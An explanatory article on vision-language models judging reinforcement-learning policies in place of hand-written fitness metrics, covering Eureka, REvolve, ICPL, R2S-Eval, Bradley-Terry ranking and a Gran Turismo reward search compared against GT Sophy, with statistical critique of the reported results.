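# Vision-language models as judges of reinforcement-learning policies: replacing the fitness metric, and how far the judges agree with people

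## What is a fitness metric, and why replace it?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. An agent, such as a simulated robot or a car in a video game, acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and changes its behaviour to increase the total over time. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. A recorded run of a policy, stored as a log of states and actions, a video, or both, is a rollout (or trajectory). The code that returns the numbers is the reward function. Training maximises whatever that code returns, even if its author intended something else.

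A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video together with text and responds in text. Since 2025, several research groups have used VLMs to judge trained policies. The model receives recordings of two policies and a description of the task, then picks the policy that better fits the description. This verdict replaces the fitness metric, a hand-written score that people easily confuse with the reward function.

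### Reward trains, fitness selects

The reward function acts at every step of training, while the fitness metric scores finished policies so that we can choose among them. One task may need both. For example, in the benchmark that *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used, the fitness metric for a robot arm opening a cabinet is 1 if the cabinet joint has moved past a threshold and 0 otherwise. This is a good test of success but a poor training signal, because an untrained arm almost never opens anything and so would almost always receive zero. One reward function that worked well has terms for how close the gripper is to the handle, how close the two fingers are to it, and how far the drawer has come out, so the arm gets some reward just for reaching in the right direction.

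Comparing many reward functions requires a fitness metric that is independent of them and scores every policy on the same scale. Each policy's own reward can't be used for this, because one function may give 1,000 points for standing still and another 2 points for a perfect run.

Ma and colleagues gave this search a formal statement, the reward generation problem, by adapting an older definition from Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto. The givens are an environment $M$ (its states, its actions and the rule by which one state leads to the next), a text $l$ that describes the task, a training algorithm $A_M$ that turns any reward function $R$ into a policy, and a fitness function $F$ that turns any policy into a number. The problem is to write the code of a reward function $R$ for which

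$$F(A_M(R))$$

is as large as possible. Evaluating this expression for a single $R$ takes a whole training run. The searcher can also only query $F$, policy by policy, and has no gradient that would point towards a better $R$. What remains is to propose candidates (a candidate is one reward function together with the policy trained on it), score them and propose again.

### How Eureka searches

Eureka automated that loop in 2023 with GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest language model. One run goes as follows:

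1. GPT-4 receives the task description and the part of the environment's source code that defines states and actions, and writes 16 reward functions in Python.
2. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trains one policy on each function that executes, with the same settings for all.
3. $F$ scores the policies. The best candidate survives and the search discards the rest.
4. A script turns the survivor's training log into text. It lists the value of each term of the reward, and the value of $F$, at intervals during training. Ma and colleagues call this reward reflection.
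5. GPT-4 receives the surviving code and the log, and writes 16 new versions.

The search runs for five rounds and restarts five times from scratch, producing up to 400 candidates per task. In one example, a robot hand had to turn an object to a target orientation. The first surviving reward had a single term for rotation, which stayed at around 0.3 in the log while the success count climbed towards 9. GPT-4 kept the term and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. The score rose from 9.29 to 10.43.

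Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot, against reward functions written by the experts who built the tasks. They report that Eureka beat the experts on 83% of tasks, with an average normalised gain of 52%. In their breakdown, Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine tasks in one benchmark and on 15 of 20 two-handed tasks in another. Those 24 tasks are 83% of the 29, so the reported figure seems to count ties as wins.

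In one ablation (a rerun with one part removed), GPT-4 saw only the values of $F$ and not those of the separate reward terms, and the average normalised score on the first benchmark fell by 28.6%. Two rounds of 16 attempts did better than 32 first attempts, so revision helped even when the total number of attempts was the same. Scores dropped with the weaker GPT-3.5 but still matched or exceeded the experts' on most tasks of the first benchmark.

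None of these ablations removes $F$, which the system uses at nearly every stage. It uses $F$ to select the survivor of each round and to track the best candidate across rounds and restarts. The text sent back to GPT-4 includes $F$, along with advice to rewrite the whole function if success rates stay near zero. The system scores each training run at the saved checkpoint with the best $F$. It also uses $F$ to grade the final result, so the 83% measures how well the search raises $F$, not whether people would like the resulting behaviour.

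Ma and colleagues checked this on one task, in which a humanoid had to run as fast as possible and $F$ was forward progress. They trained a second version using comments from a person who watched the humanoid, in place of the automatic log, and then showed 20 people a video of each version in random order. A large majority preferred the version trained on written comments, which had a steadier gait but ran a bit slower and so had a lower $F$. This is a single task and a small sample, but it shows that people can prefer a policy with a lower score, even on one of the simplest goals in the benchmark.

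Even with a better search method, the fitness metric $F$ still determines which candidates look promising. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, replaced Eureka's method of keeping only the best candidate with a tree search that can return to earlier branches, and reported better results than previous methods on 17 tasks, but the search still uses $F$ to choose among branches. The choice of selector also matters a great deal, because Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, found that the average candidate fails and that success depends on finding the rare good one.

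### When nobody can write the metric

Eureka's benchmarks came with fitness metrics, most of which fit on one line. But many goals are easy to recognise and hard to write down. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), which describes a search for reward functions in a racing game, gives the example of winning races "while maintaining good sportsmanship". Most people who watch motor racing can spot a driver who lacks sportsmanship, but to write a formula for it using positions and speeds, someone has to decide in advance how much contact is too much and who had the right to the corner, among other things.

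A second difficulty is that the metric may be no easier to design than the reward. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024), in *REvolve*, call this a chicken-and-egg dilemma, because anyone able to write a good fitness measure could arguably have written a good reward function. Their own driving task supports this, since much of what went into its metric was also needed for its reward function. The metric, which they wrote for comparison, gives −1 for a collision, penalises speeds outside a permitted range and departures from the planned path, and otherwise averages a speed score with a distance score. It has ten constants to set. The expert reward function uses the same target speed, 9 to 10.5 metres per second, and also rewards staying near the path.

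I would not stretch the dilemma to every task, and the cabinet shows why.

In that case, the metric is one threshold, while the reward needs three terms with well-chosen scales. A metric is easier to write than a reward whenever the simulator can directly check for success, because a metric does not have to guide learning. The dilemma is a real problem when quality depends on how something is done.

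Sometimes a fitness metric exists but is impractical to use. The Gran Turismo paper by Ma and colleagues mentions the case where $F$ is a human expert's opinion, which the search would need for every candidate.

One option is to have a language model write the metric too. Cardenoso and Caarls built a system that derives performance measures from a text description of the task and applies them to the simulator's numerical logs. In their experiments, it does as well as Eureka or better. The system saves the engineer work, but the metric is still a formula over logged numbers, so this approach helps least with goals like sportsmanship.

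### People as the metric

The older alternative to a fitness metric is to have a person watch the policy. In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a language model writes one reward function at a time. After each training run, the user watches videos of the policy and writes a comment, which goes into the next prompt. When the instruction "control the Ant to lie down" produced a four-legged robot lying the wrong way up, a comment about the torso's orientation fixed it. On a harder task, stacking one cube on another, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly one when the first draft of the reward function drew on an expert-written example from another task. Drafts written without an example improved less. The researchers wrote the comments, using only the videos and learning curves, so the result provides little evidence of how well untrained users would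 do.

Text2Reward has no selection step to speak of, because there is only ever one candidate to look at. REvolve has 16 per generation, for seven generations, and people supply the fitness score. Evaluators see two clips of 30 to 40 seconds each, choose the better one or declare a tie, and tick boxes for what was good or bad. An Elo system, the method that ranks chess players, turns the choices into scores. Every candidate starts at 1,500. If candidates A and B have scores $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, the expected result for A is

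$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\sigma_B - \sigma_A)/400}}$$

and after the comparison A's score moves by 32 times the difference between the actual result (1, 0.5 or 0) and $E_A$. Beating a stronger candidate therefore earns more than beating a weak one.

Hazra and colleagues also ran the same search with a hand-written metric in place of the people. A fresh group of evaluators then compared the best policies and ranked the human-guided one higher in driving, humanoid running and opening a door with a robot hand. The gaps are 46 to 72 Elo points, which under the Elo formula means winning about 57% to 60% of comparisons. The advantage is real but moderate, and it comes from two random seeds. Selection may not explain all of it, because the human-guided search also received the ticked comments, which are more detailed than the automatic log.

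In-context preference learning, from Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *ICPL*, asks for less. In each of five rounds a language model writes six reward functions, and a person picks the video they like most and the one they like least. Both reward functions go back to the model as a good and a bad example. Finding the best of six takes five pairwise comparisons and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four. Five rounds make 45, and choosing among the five round winners adds four more. For $K$ candidates and $N$ rounds the total is

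$$Q = (K-1) \times 2N - 1$$

or 49 in this case. Yu and colleagues report that older preference-based methods, which learn a reward model from scratch, needed over 30 times as many comparisons. The scores were also comparable to Eureka's. But in those tests the benchmark's own metric played the part of the person, and it never tires or changes its mind.

In the journal version of *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), feedback from real people produced an average gain of 18.4% over a search without feedback, less than the 27.4% with the simulated person. Much of the 18.4% comes from a quadcopter task in which the variation between runs is far larger than the gain. The other four tasks gained about 9% on average, and two of them gained only around 1%.

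The more telling trial had no metric. The task was to make a humanoid jump like a real human. The most common solution was to lift one leg and push off with the other, but in the first round the volunteer chose a humanoid that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs and never got off the floor. A metric for leaving the ground would have counted the one-legged push-off as a jump and eliminated the volunteer's choice. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the humanoid was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before take-off, and 17 of 20 other volunteers preferred it to the best result of a search without feedback.

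People can't evaluate every task well either. Yu and colleagues left out a task in which a robot dog follows random velocity commands, because nobody could tell from the video whether the robot was following them. A state-based metric, computed from the simulator's data, can easily measure this.

| System | What the person does | Candidates per round | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text2Reward | Watches videos, writes a comment | 1 | One comment per candidate |
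| REvolve | Chooses the better of two clips, ticks boxes | 16 | 200 comparisons per round, 1,400 in all |
| ICPL | Picks the best and the worst video | 6 | 9 comparisons per round, 49 in all |

REvolve's 1,400 comparisons come from ten evaluators who each judged 20 pairs in each of seven generations. Watching the clips one after the other would take roughly 23 to 31 hours in total. ICPL seems to need few comparisons mainly because its batches are small. With Eureka's 16 candidates per round, the formula gives 149 comparisons for one run and about 750 for five restarts. The number of comparisons in these schemes grows in proportion to the number of candidates. It would grow faster if every candidate in a batch were compared with every other, from 15 pairs for six candidates to 120 for 16.

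Waiting for policies to train may burden human evaluators more than watching them does. Each round requires training new policies, which in ICPL meant several hours between rounds of choices. In REvolve, each generation of driving policies took about 50 hours to train on 16 high-end processors, so seven generations take about two weeks, with evaluators needed at the end of each generation. In their Gran Turismo work, Ma and colleagues argue that human effort on this scale largely defeats the purpose of an automated search, and they used a VLM to make the comparisons instead.

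## How does a VLM compare two policies and pick a winner?

Each round of the Gran Turismo search trains five policies and selects one to build on. To choose it, Ma and colleagues have a VLM judge compare every pair of policies, which produces ten pairwise preferences. A statistical model then estimates each policy's strength from these preferences, and the search keeps the strongest.

*R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two stages to rank six robot policies on seven tabletop tasks, such as covering a ball with a cup. Its goal is to evaluate robots rather than search for reward functions, but the judging problem is the same, and it solves several parts of that problem differently.

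### Recording the rollouts

To keep comparisons fair, R2S-Eval pairs videos of the same task from the same starting positions, so neither policy can win because it had an easier start. Every task supplies the same number of comparisons. All videos use the same camera, rendering and frame-sampling settings, so a visual quirk in one policy's videos is less likely to sway the judge. Each policy has 1,400 videos, all from a simulator that the researchers calibrated to match a real robot.

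The Gran Turismo policies all drive the same car on the same track and start last against 19 drivers built into the game, but the judge sees only one race per policy. The built-in drivers vary from race to race, so the judge's verdicts during the search partly reflect luck. To account for this variation in their final evaluation, Ma and colleagues ran 100 races per policy and kept only the middle half of the results.

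The next choice is how much of each rollout to show the judge. In Ma and colleagues' work, a four-lap race lasts 10 to 30 minutes, and the judge receives only the first lap or the first three minutes, whichever ends sooner. The video runs at ten frames per second because good conduct in racing can depend on very brief events. Three minutes at that rate is 1,800 frames per policy, so they cut the footage into 15-second clips of 150 frames each. R2S-Eval's tasks are short enough to show the whole video at the same frame rate, and when a video is too long for the model, the system keeps fewer, evenly spaced frames.

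Some judges see much less. In 2024, Wang, Sun and colleagues, in *RL-VLM-F*, asked a VLM to compare single images. This suits a task like folding a cloth diagonally, where one picture of the result shows how well it went, but a still image can't show a jerky movement or a car forcing another off the road. Ni, Lu and Cai (2026), in *CoRe*, measured what a few more frames add. On ten simulated robot tasks, they compared verdicts on single images with verdicts on short clips, from which the VLM received three frames each:

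| What the judge sees | Correct | Wrong | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image per rollout | 41.6% | 15.6% | 42.8% |
| A short clip per rollout | 51.5% | 15.0% | 33.5% |

The clips mostly turned abstentions into correct verdicts, and the share of wrong verdicts hardly changed. A verdict counts as correct here if it picks the rollout that got further with the task, so the test doesn't measure whether video helps a judge notice *how* a robot did something. The rule in the CoRe prompt is to prefer the clip whose last frame is closer to a picture of the finished task, so a judge can follow it and ignore most of the video. Taken literally, this rule would favour a robot that drives a nail in with the hammer's handle over one that uses the head and gets slightly less far.

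More frames can also mean less detail in each. In *Evaluating VLMs' Spatial Reasoning Over Robot Motion*, Wu, Zhang and Brandão (2026) had VLMs pick the robot path that best matched an instruction such as staying away from a window. When they packed screenshots of each movement into one large picture, accuracy was barely above chance, which they attribute to the small size of each screenshot. Drawing all the paths as coloured dots in a single view of the room worked best, and the strongest model was then right 71.4% of the time on navigation tasks. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the number of tokens (the units in which a model processes its input) that they allowed for the image.

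The last choice about input is whether to add state data, the simulator's record of what happened. The Gran Turismo judge receives the game's data for every frame, with documentation of the variables, and it agreed with people less often when it had only the video. R2S-Eval's judge gets only the video and the task name. The method can therefore be used where no simulator log exists, but the judge has to infer everything, including how hard a robot hand is squeezing, from the video.

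### From footage to a verdict

In Gran Turismo and R2S-Eval, a VLM first describes the behaviour in the videos, and a second prompt then asks which description is better. RL-VLM-F did the same with single images. Its first prompt asks what each image shows and whether the images differ in how well they achieve the goal, and the second includes those answers and asks for a label.

In Gran Turismo, the VLM (OpenAI's GPT-4.1) receives a 15-second clip of one policy, the matching clip of the other, and the goal as the user wrote it. It must describe and compare the clips in enough detail that a reader could evaluate the agents "without watching the video". The prompt also includes one definition from the game's designers, that a car is out of bounds when any of its four tyres leaves the racing area. The VLM does this for up to 12 pairs of clips. A language model then reads all the comparisons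 together and returns the number of the better agent with a brief explanation.

R2S-Eval's VLM describes each video alone, under four fixed headings:

- **Motion smoothness:** hesitation, jitter, pauses and unnecessary adjustments.
- **Continuity:** whether one step flows into the next.
- **Task success:** which steps the robot visibly completed, ending in one of three labels (successful, partially successful or failed).
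- **Force control:** visible signs such as slipping, wobbling or squeezing.

The model is instructed to avoid generic descriptions and to report even small flaws. The second prompt contains two of these descriptions, labelled A and B, and the answer must be a single letter.

Ma and colleagues say that showing two clips side by side was important because judging which agent is better matters more than describing each one accurately. For example, a VLM that overestimates the speed of every car can still compare two cars correctly. The paper gives no figures to support this claim, but it seems plausible.

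Describing videos separately lets each description be reused, whereas a VLM that compares videos side by side has to process a policy's footage again for every opponent. For five policies with 12 clips each, side-by-side comparison takes 120 two-clip requests, while separate description takes 60 one-clip requests. The gap widens as the number of comparisons grows. At its largest setting, R2S-Eval makes 2,000 comparisons for each of 15 pairs of policies, or 30,000 in total, from 8,400 videos.

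Separate descriptions probably need fixed headings, since otherwise one might cover smoothness and the other only success. Choosing those headings brings back part of the work of writing a metric, though this is easier in words than in a formula. In both designs, the model that picks the winner receives only text, so it can't recover anything the description left out.

#### Ties and order

RL-VLM-F and CoRe let the model answer −1 when it sees no meaningful difference. This works because they use the verdicts to train a reward model, and the uncertain pairs can be left out of training. A search that must pick one policy from ten verdicts has fewer to discard. Gran Turismo and R2S-Eval both force a choice, but a forced verdict on two nearly identical rollouts may be little better than chance.

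The order of presentation also matters in those close calls. Wang, Ruan and colleagues repeated comparisons with A and B swapped and found that the judges chose the same video 91.5% of the time. When two videos were nearly tied, the judges slightly favoured the one shown as A. R2S-Eval assigns the positions at random, so over thousands of comparisons this bias should favour no policy.

This doesn't work as well in Gran Turismo, where each pair gets one verdict in one order. Asking again with the clips swapped would double the verdicts to 20, and each policy could get half a win when the two answers disagree. The 91.5% figure may also be too optimistic for this design. R2S-Eval swapped two finished descriptions, but in Gran Turismo both clips are in the prompt when the VLM writes its description, so their order could affect the description as well.

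### Why not just ask for a score?

A simpler method, pointwise judging, has the VLM score each rollout separately. Five policies need only five scores, compared with ten verdicts in pairwise judging, and the gap grows with the number of policies. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) describes a pointwise system that uses a VLM to score progress in every frame from the video and the simulator's state data. The rollout's score is the average over the last 30% of frames, where success or failure is easiest to see.

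The main argument against scores is that they are less accurate than pairwise comparisons. *GenArena* (2026) reports that comparing pairs was consistently better than scoring when the same open models used both methods on generated images, edited images and generated video. On edited images, a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters that compared pairs beat a specialised scoring model with 72 billion.

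*TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models' judgements of robot videos correlate with human ratings, where 1 is a perfect match in rank order and 0 is no relation. The paper's own model reached 0.55 when it compared pairs and 0.42 when it gave scores from 1 to 5, and the other models tested also did better with pairs. In about 20% of the pairs in the training data, which another model had labelled, the two methods disagreed, and the video with the lower score won the direct comparison. The researchers resolved these disagreements by keeping the verdicts and changing the scores.

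Wu and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. In their path-selection test, the model was less accurate when it scored each path in a separate request than when it saw all the paths together. They suspect that the model's standard shifts from one request to the next.

Whether pairwise judging is better depends on the model and the purpose. *WorldReasonBench* (2026), a benchmark for video generators, includes a separate test of VLM judges called WorldRewardBench. A pairwise judge came first in that test, with 74.35% agreement when ties are excluded. But Gemini 3.1 was more than ten percentage points behind in pairwise judging, even though it was competitive at scoring videos one at a time. The paper recommends these pointwise scores for measuring how good a single video is. This matters for policies because pairwise verdicts always produce a winner, even if every policy is terrible.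 A search that relies on them needs another way to detect that no policy has worked.

A VLM can also rank several rollouts in a single prompt. Katkuri (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, trained reward models on such rankings for simulated robot tasks, and the resulting policies did about as well as those trained using pairwise verdicts. With long videos, though, fitting several rollouts into one prompt would leave less room for each.

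### From ten verdicts to one winner

Both Gran Turismo and R2S-Eval combine their verdicts with the Bradley-Terry model. According to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Ernst Zermelo first described it in 1928 for chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Each policy $i$ has a strength $\theta_i$, and the probability that $i$ beats $j$ is

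$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\exp(\theta_i)}{\exp(\theta_i) + \exp(\theta_j)}$$

Equal strengths give each policy a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives the stronger policy 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The Elo system that REvolve used for its human evaluators has the same curve in different units (400 Elo points are about 2.3 units of $\theta$). But Elo adjusts its scores after every comparison, so the order of the comparisons affects the result, while a Bradley-Terry fit uses all the verdicts at once.

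To fit the model, we look for the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. Write $P_{ij}$ for the probability above and $M_{ij}$ for the number of times $i$ beat $j$. If the verdicts are independent, the logarithm of their joint probability, called the log-likelihood, is

$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_{i<j} \left[ M_{ij} \log P_{ij} + M_{ji} \log P_{ji} \right]$$

Only differences between strengths matter, so we can require them to sum to zero. At the maximum, the slope of $\ell$ with respect to each $\theta_i$ is zero, which gives a simple condition:

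$$w_i = \sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij} P_{ij}$$

Here $w_i$ is the number of wins for policy $i$ and $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between $i$ and $j$. In other words, the number of wins that the model predicts for each policy has to equal the number it actually got. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe an easy way to solve this, which dates from 1957. With $\pi_i = \exp(\theta_i)$, start from any positive values and keep replacing each $\pi_i$ with

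$$\frac{w_i}{\sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij}/(\pi_i + \pi_j)}$$

until the values stop changing.

#### A worked example

Suppose that a judge compares five policies, each pair once, with these results:

| Policy | Beat | Lost to | Wins | Strength θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | E | 3 | 1.01 |
| B | C, D, E | A | 3 | 1.01 |
| C | D, E | A, B | 2 | 0 |
| D | E | A, B, C | 1 | −1.01 |
| E | A | B, C, D | 1 | −1.01 |

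We can check the fit for A by adding up its predicted chances of winning: 50% against B, 73% against C, and 88% against each of D and E. They add up to 3 expected wins, apart from rounding, and A won 3.

A and B tie, even though A beat B. To see why, substitute the formula for $P_{ij}$ into the log-likelihood and collect the terms:

$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_i w_i \theta_i - \sum_{i<j} n_{ij} \log\left(\exp(\theta_i) + \exp(\theta_j)\right)$$

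The verdicts now appear only as win counts, so it doesn't matter which opponents a policy beat. When every pair is compared once, all the $n_{ij}$ are 1 and the second sum is symmetric in the policies. A policy with more wins therefore gets a higher strength, and policies with equal wins get equal strengths.

The example also contains a circle, in which A beat B, B beat E, and E beat A. If we reverse all three verdicts, every policy keeps the same number of wins and therefore the same strength. The model places all policies on a single scale, so it can only treat such a circle as chance. Hamilton and colleagues explain that a single scale also makes odds multiply. If A is a 2-to-1 favourite over B, and B is a 3-to-1 favourite over C, then A must be a 6-to-1 favourite over C.

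The Gran Turismo search keeps the policy with the highest strength, but Ma and colleagues don't say what happens in a tie. With only ten verdicts, ties can't be very rare. If each verdict were a coin toss, at least two policies would share first place in 424 of the 1,024 possible outcomes, or 41% of the time. A competent judge would presumably produce fewer ties. The obvious tie-breaks are the direct verdict between the leaders, which here favours A, or further comparisons between them.

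#### When a policy wins everything

If one verdict changes so that A also beats E, A wins all four of its comparisons, and the model has to predict exactly four wins. But each of A's four win probabilities is below 1 for any finite strength, so their sum is always below 4. Raising $\theta_A$ always improves the fit, and no finite value is best.

In this case the other strengths have no finite estimates either, because the results now form a perfect order from A down to E, and the fit keeps improving as the gaps grow. Finite estimates exist only if we can't split the policies into two groups where one group won every comparison against the other. Without finite estimates, the fitting procedure runs until it reaches its iteration limit, and the strength we get for A depends on where it stopped. We can still tell which policy came first, but the size of A's lead is meaningless.

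In R2S-Eval, the weakest of six robot policies succeeded in about 2% of its trials. Its strength was 0.00 under two of the eight VLMs tested as judges, on a scale where the six policies' strengths add up to 100.

#### What the model adds to counting wins

The Bradley-Terry model picks the same winner in Gran Turismo as a count of wins would. It also gives the same ranking as a count of wins in R2S-Eval, because every pair of policies there is compared equally often. Butler and Whelan state the general result that the model ranks competitors by their win record when the schedule is balanced in this way. In both cases, the model adds only an estimate of how far apart the policies are.

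The model is useful for ranking when the schedule is uneven, because three wins against strong policies should then count for more than three against weak ones. A schedule can become uneven by accident, for instance if the judge abstains or a safety filter blocks some videos, as happened with 22 of the 5,969 pairs that GPT-5.4 was meant to judge in the *WorldReasonBench* paper.

It is also possible to extend the model to handle ties and position bias. For position bias, Butler and Whelan describe a version that sports statisticians use for home advantage. If policy $i$ appears first, its chance of winning becomes

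$$P_{ij} = \frac{\gamma \pi_i}{\gamma \pi_i + \pi_j}$$

and the fit estimates $\gamma$ along with the strengths. A value above 1 means that the judge favours whichever rollout it sees first. Ten verdicts are far too few to estimate this reliably, but a few hundred could show a strong bias and correct the ranking for it.

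## Did selection by a VLM work in Gran Turismo?

The Gran Turismo search produced good racing agents. In three of ten runs, the final agent beat GT Sophy, a champion-level agent whose reward function took experts years to design. It is much less clear that the VLM's choices were responsible. One of the authors also guided the search with written comments, and when Ma and colleagues removed those comments but kept the VLM, most of the final agents collided too much or spent too long off the track.

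### The agent to beat

Sony AI built GT Sophy to race in the Gran Turismo games. In October 2021 it beat four of the world's best players by 104 points to 52, and a version of it is now a permanent opponent in Gran Turismo 7. Its reward function has eight components: rewards for progress along the track and for passing, one penalty each for leaving the track and hitting walls, and two each for collisions and erratic steering.

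Sportsmanship was the hardest part to get right. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) reports that a week before an exhibition race in July 2021, internal tests showed GT Sophy crashing into opponents on purpose. Testers at the game's developer warned that it would be disqualified for such driving, and the team had to adjust the reward and train new agents within days. The team had no precise rules to work from because human stewards in racing watch replays and decide each case in context.

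Ma and colleagues wanted to see whether their system could match GT Sophy from a single sentence, "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". They kept the sentence vague on purpose to avoid hinting at what a good reward function looks like.

### One round of the search

1. A language model writes ten reward functions. It first describes the components in English and then turns them into Python, with a weight for each component.
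2. A filter keeps the five functions that best fit the judge's earlier preferences.
3. Reinforcement learning trains one policy on each of the five. To speed this up, a fifth of the training samples come from the previous round. The runs are still short, and the policies have probably not converged when they end.
4. The VLM judge compares all ten pairs of policies, and the search keeps the strongest.
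5. One of the authors watches the winner drive and writes a comment. The language model receives this comment along with the winner's code and a log of what each component paid out during training. It can then change a weight, or rewrite, remove or add a component.

A run trains 20 policies over four rounds and uses 40 verdicts from the judge. The person comments only on the winner of each round and never compares policies. This is far less work than the 1,400 comparisons in REvolve, but the comments come from someone who knows both racing and reward design.

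### The trajectory alignment coefficient

Training is the slow part of each round, so the filter in step 2 is meant to discard weak reward functions before training begins. A good reward function should give more points to the races that the judge preferred. We can check this without training by adding up the points the new function would have given to recorded races.

The filter's score is the trajectory alignment coefficient. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced it to measure how well a reward function matches a person's preferences. For a set of pairs of rollouts, let $P$ be the number on which the reward function and the person agree, and $Q$ the number on which they disagree. Let $X_0$ be the number of pairs that tie only under the reward function, and $Y_0$ the number that tie only for the person. Then

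$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Muslimani and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose reward function gives 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A risky driver who arrives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, so the reward function ranks the risky driver above the parked car. Most people would rank them the other way round. The four options (safe, risky, parked and crashed) make six pairs. The two rankings match on five pairs and differ on one, with no ties, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

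In Gran Turismo, the VLM's verdicts replace the person's. The VLM can't declare a tie, and two races will rarely get the same number of points, so the coefficient is the share of verdicts that a function matches, rescaled. A function that matches eight of ten verdicts scores (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6, and one that matches five scores 0.

With only ten verdicts, the coefficient can take just eleven values, so several of the ten new functions will often have the same score. The functions are also similar. When Ma and colleagues sorted 200 of them by type of component, every one rewarded progress and penalised both collisions and leaving the track. Many of them would probably rank the same five races in nearly the same order.

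Ma and colleagues checked whether the filter could have worked. They pooled the 400 verdicts from all ten runs and computed each function's coefficient on random subsets of different sizes. They then predicted that the judge had preferred the policy from whichever of two reward functions had the higher coefficient. The predictions were comfortably better than chance only once the subsets reached around 100 verdicts. A run has no verdicts in its first round and, even if it pools everything it has collected, only 10 in the second, 20 in the third and 30 in the fourth. Ma and colleagues concluded that the filter probably did little for their results. The true requirement may be higher than 100, because the 400 verdicts to be predicted included those used to compute the coefficients.

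The original work on the coefficient was more encouraging. Muslimani and colleagues found that scores based on 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores based on 1,200. But they tested this in a grid of 16 squares, and a full ranking of 12 trajectories already contains 66 pairs. They were also asking whether a small sample gives the same coefficient as a large one, which is easier than predicting which reward function will train the better policy.

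The judge could reach the 100 mark without training more policies if it also compared policies from different rounds. By the start of the fourth round, a run has trained 15 policies, which make 105 pairs. The judge would have to make 75 more comparisons to cover them all.

### How the final agents raced

Each final agent again started last against the built-in drivers, and its score was its average finishing place. An agent could still win by ramming opponents or cutting corners, so Ma and colleagues limited the time it could spend in contact with other cars and the time it could spend outside the legal racing area. An agent over either limit counted as finishing last. They added the second limit because some agents were gaining places through illegal shortcuts.

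Ma and colleagues set the limits by training five copies of GT Sophy and taking the worst collision time and the worst off-course time among them. All five copies therefore pass, and the researchers acknowledge that this favours GT Sophy. The method follows an earlier Sony study by Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025), *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing*, which used the worst collision time of a human champion.

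A sixth copy of GT Sophy would have a one-in-six chance of being the worst of the six on collisions, and the same chance on time off the track, so it would fail the limits between 17% and 33% of the time. A system whose agents drove as cleanly as GT Sophy should therefore produce about seven or eight valid agents out of ten.

The limits may also miss rare but serious incidents, because only the middle half of each agent's races counted. Lee and colleagues note that identical starts can turn into very different races after the first corner, where most collisions happen. Dropping the extremes makes the average more stable, but if a policy causes a pile-up in one race in ten and loses many places each time, the average may exclude all of those races, which a steward would care about most.

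Ma and colleagues ran three versions of the system ten times each:

| | Full system | One candidate | No human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies trained per round | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Who chooses among them | VLM judge | No choice to make | VLM judge |
| Who comments on the driving | A person | A person | A language model |
| Final agents within both limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Final agents with a better average place than GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
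| Best agent's average distance to the leading car | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m |

For comparison, GT Sophy's average distance to the leading car was 318 metres. A human expert with over 25 years of experience with the series, who regularly ranks in the top 5% of players, averaged 549 metres.

These results are impressive for a system that started from one vague sentence. But the last row of the table reports the best of ten agents, and someone who runs the system once gets a typical one. Seven of the ten agents were no better than GT Sophy. If we trained new agents on GT Sophy's reward function, we would expect roughly half of them to beat GT Sophy's average finishing place, or slightly fewer after disqualifications. So the system can match the experts' reward function and sometimes improve on it, but not reliably.

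### What did the VLM's choices add?

The one-candidate version, which recreates Xie and colleagues' earlier system Text2Reward, is the closest thing in the study to a control for the judge. Ma and colleagues point out that if the VLM's verdicts were random, the full system would in effect generate one reward function per round. The difference between the two versions should therefore show how much the selection helped, plus whatever small benefit the filter gave.

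The full system did better on every measure, but the differences are small. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large if the two versions were equally good. That probability is 58% for three successes against one, and 47% for ten valid agents against eight. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. Uncertainty from a small number of training runs is a common problem in the field, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) warns that ignoring it gives a false impression of progress. If the true rates really are 30% and 10%, it would take about 60 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference, which means training 1,200 policies for the full system alone.

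The full system also used about five times as much training, enough for roughly five one-candidate runs. If each of those runs had a 10% chance of beating GT Sophy, at least one would succeed 41% of the time, compared with 30% for the full system. On these numbers, there's no evidence that selecting within each round beats running the simpler system more often. However, five runs would need five times as many comments from the person, and someone would still have to recognise the best of the five agents.

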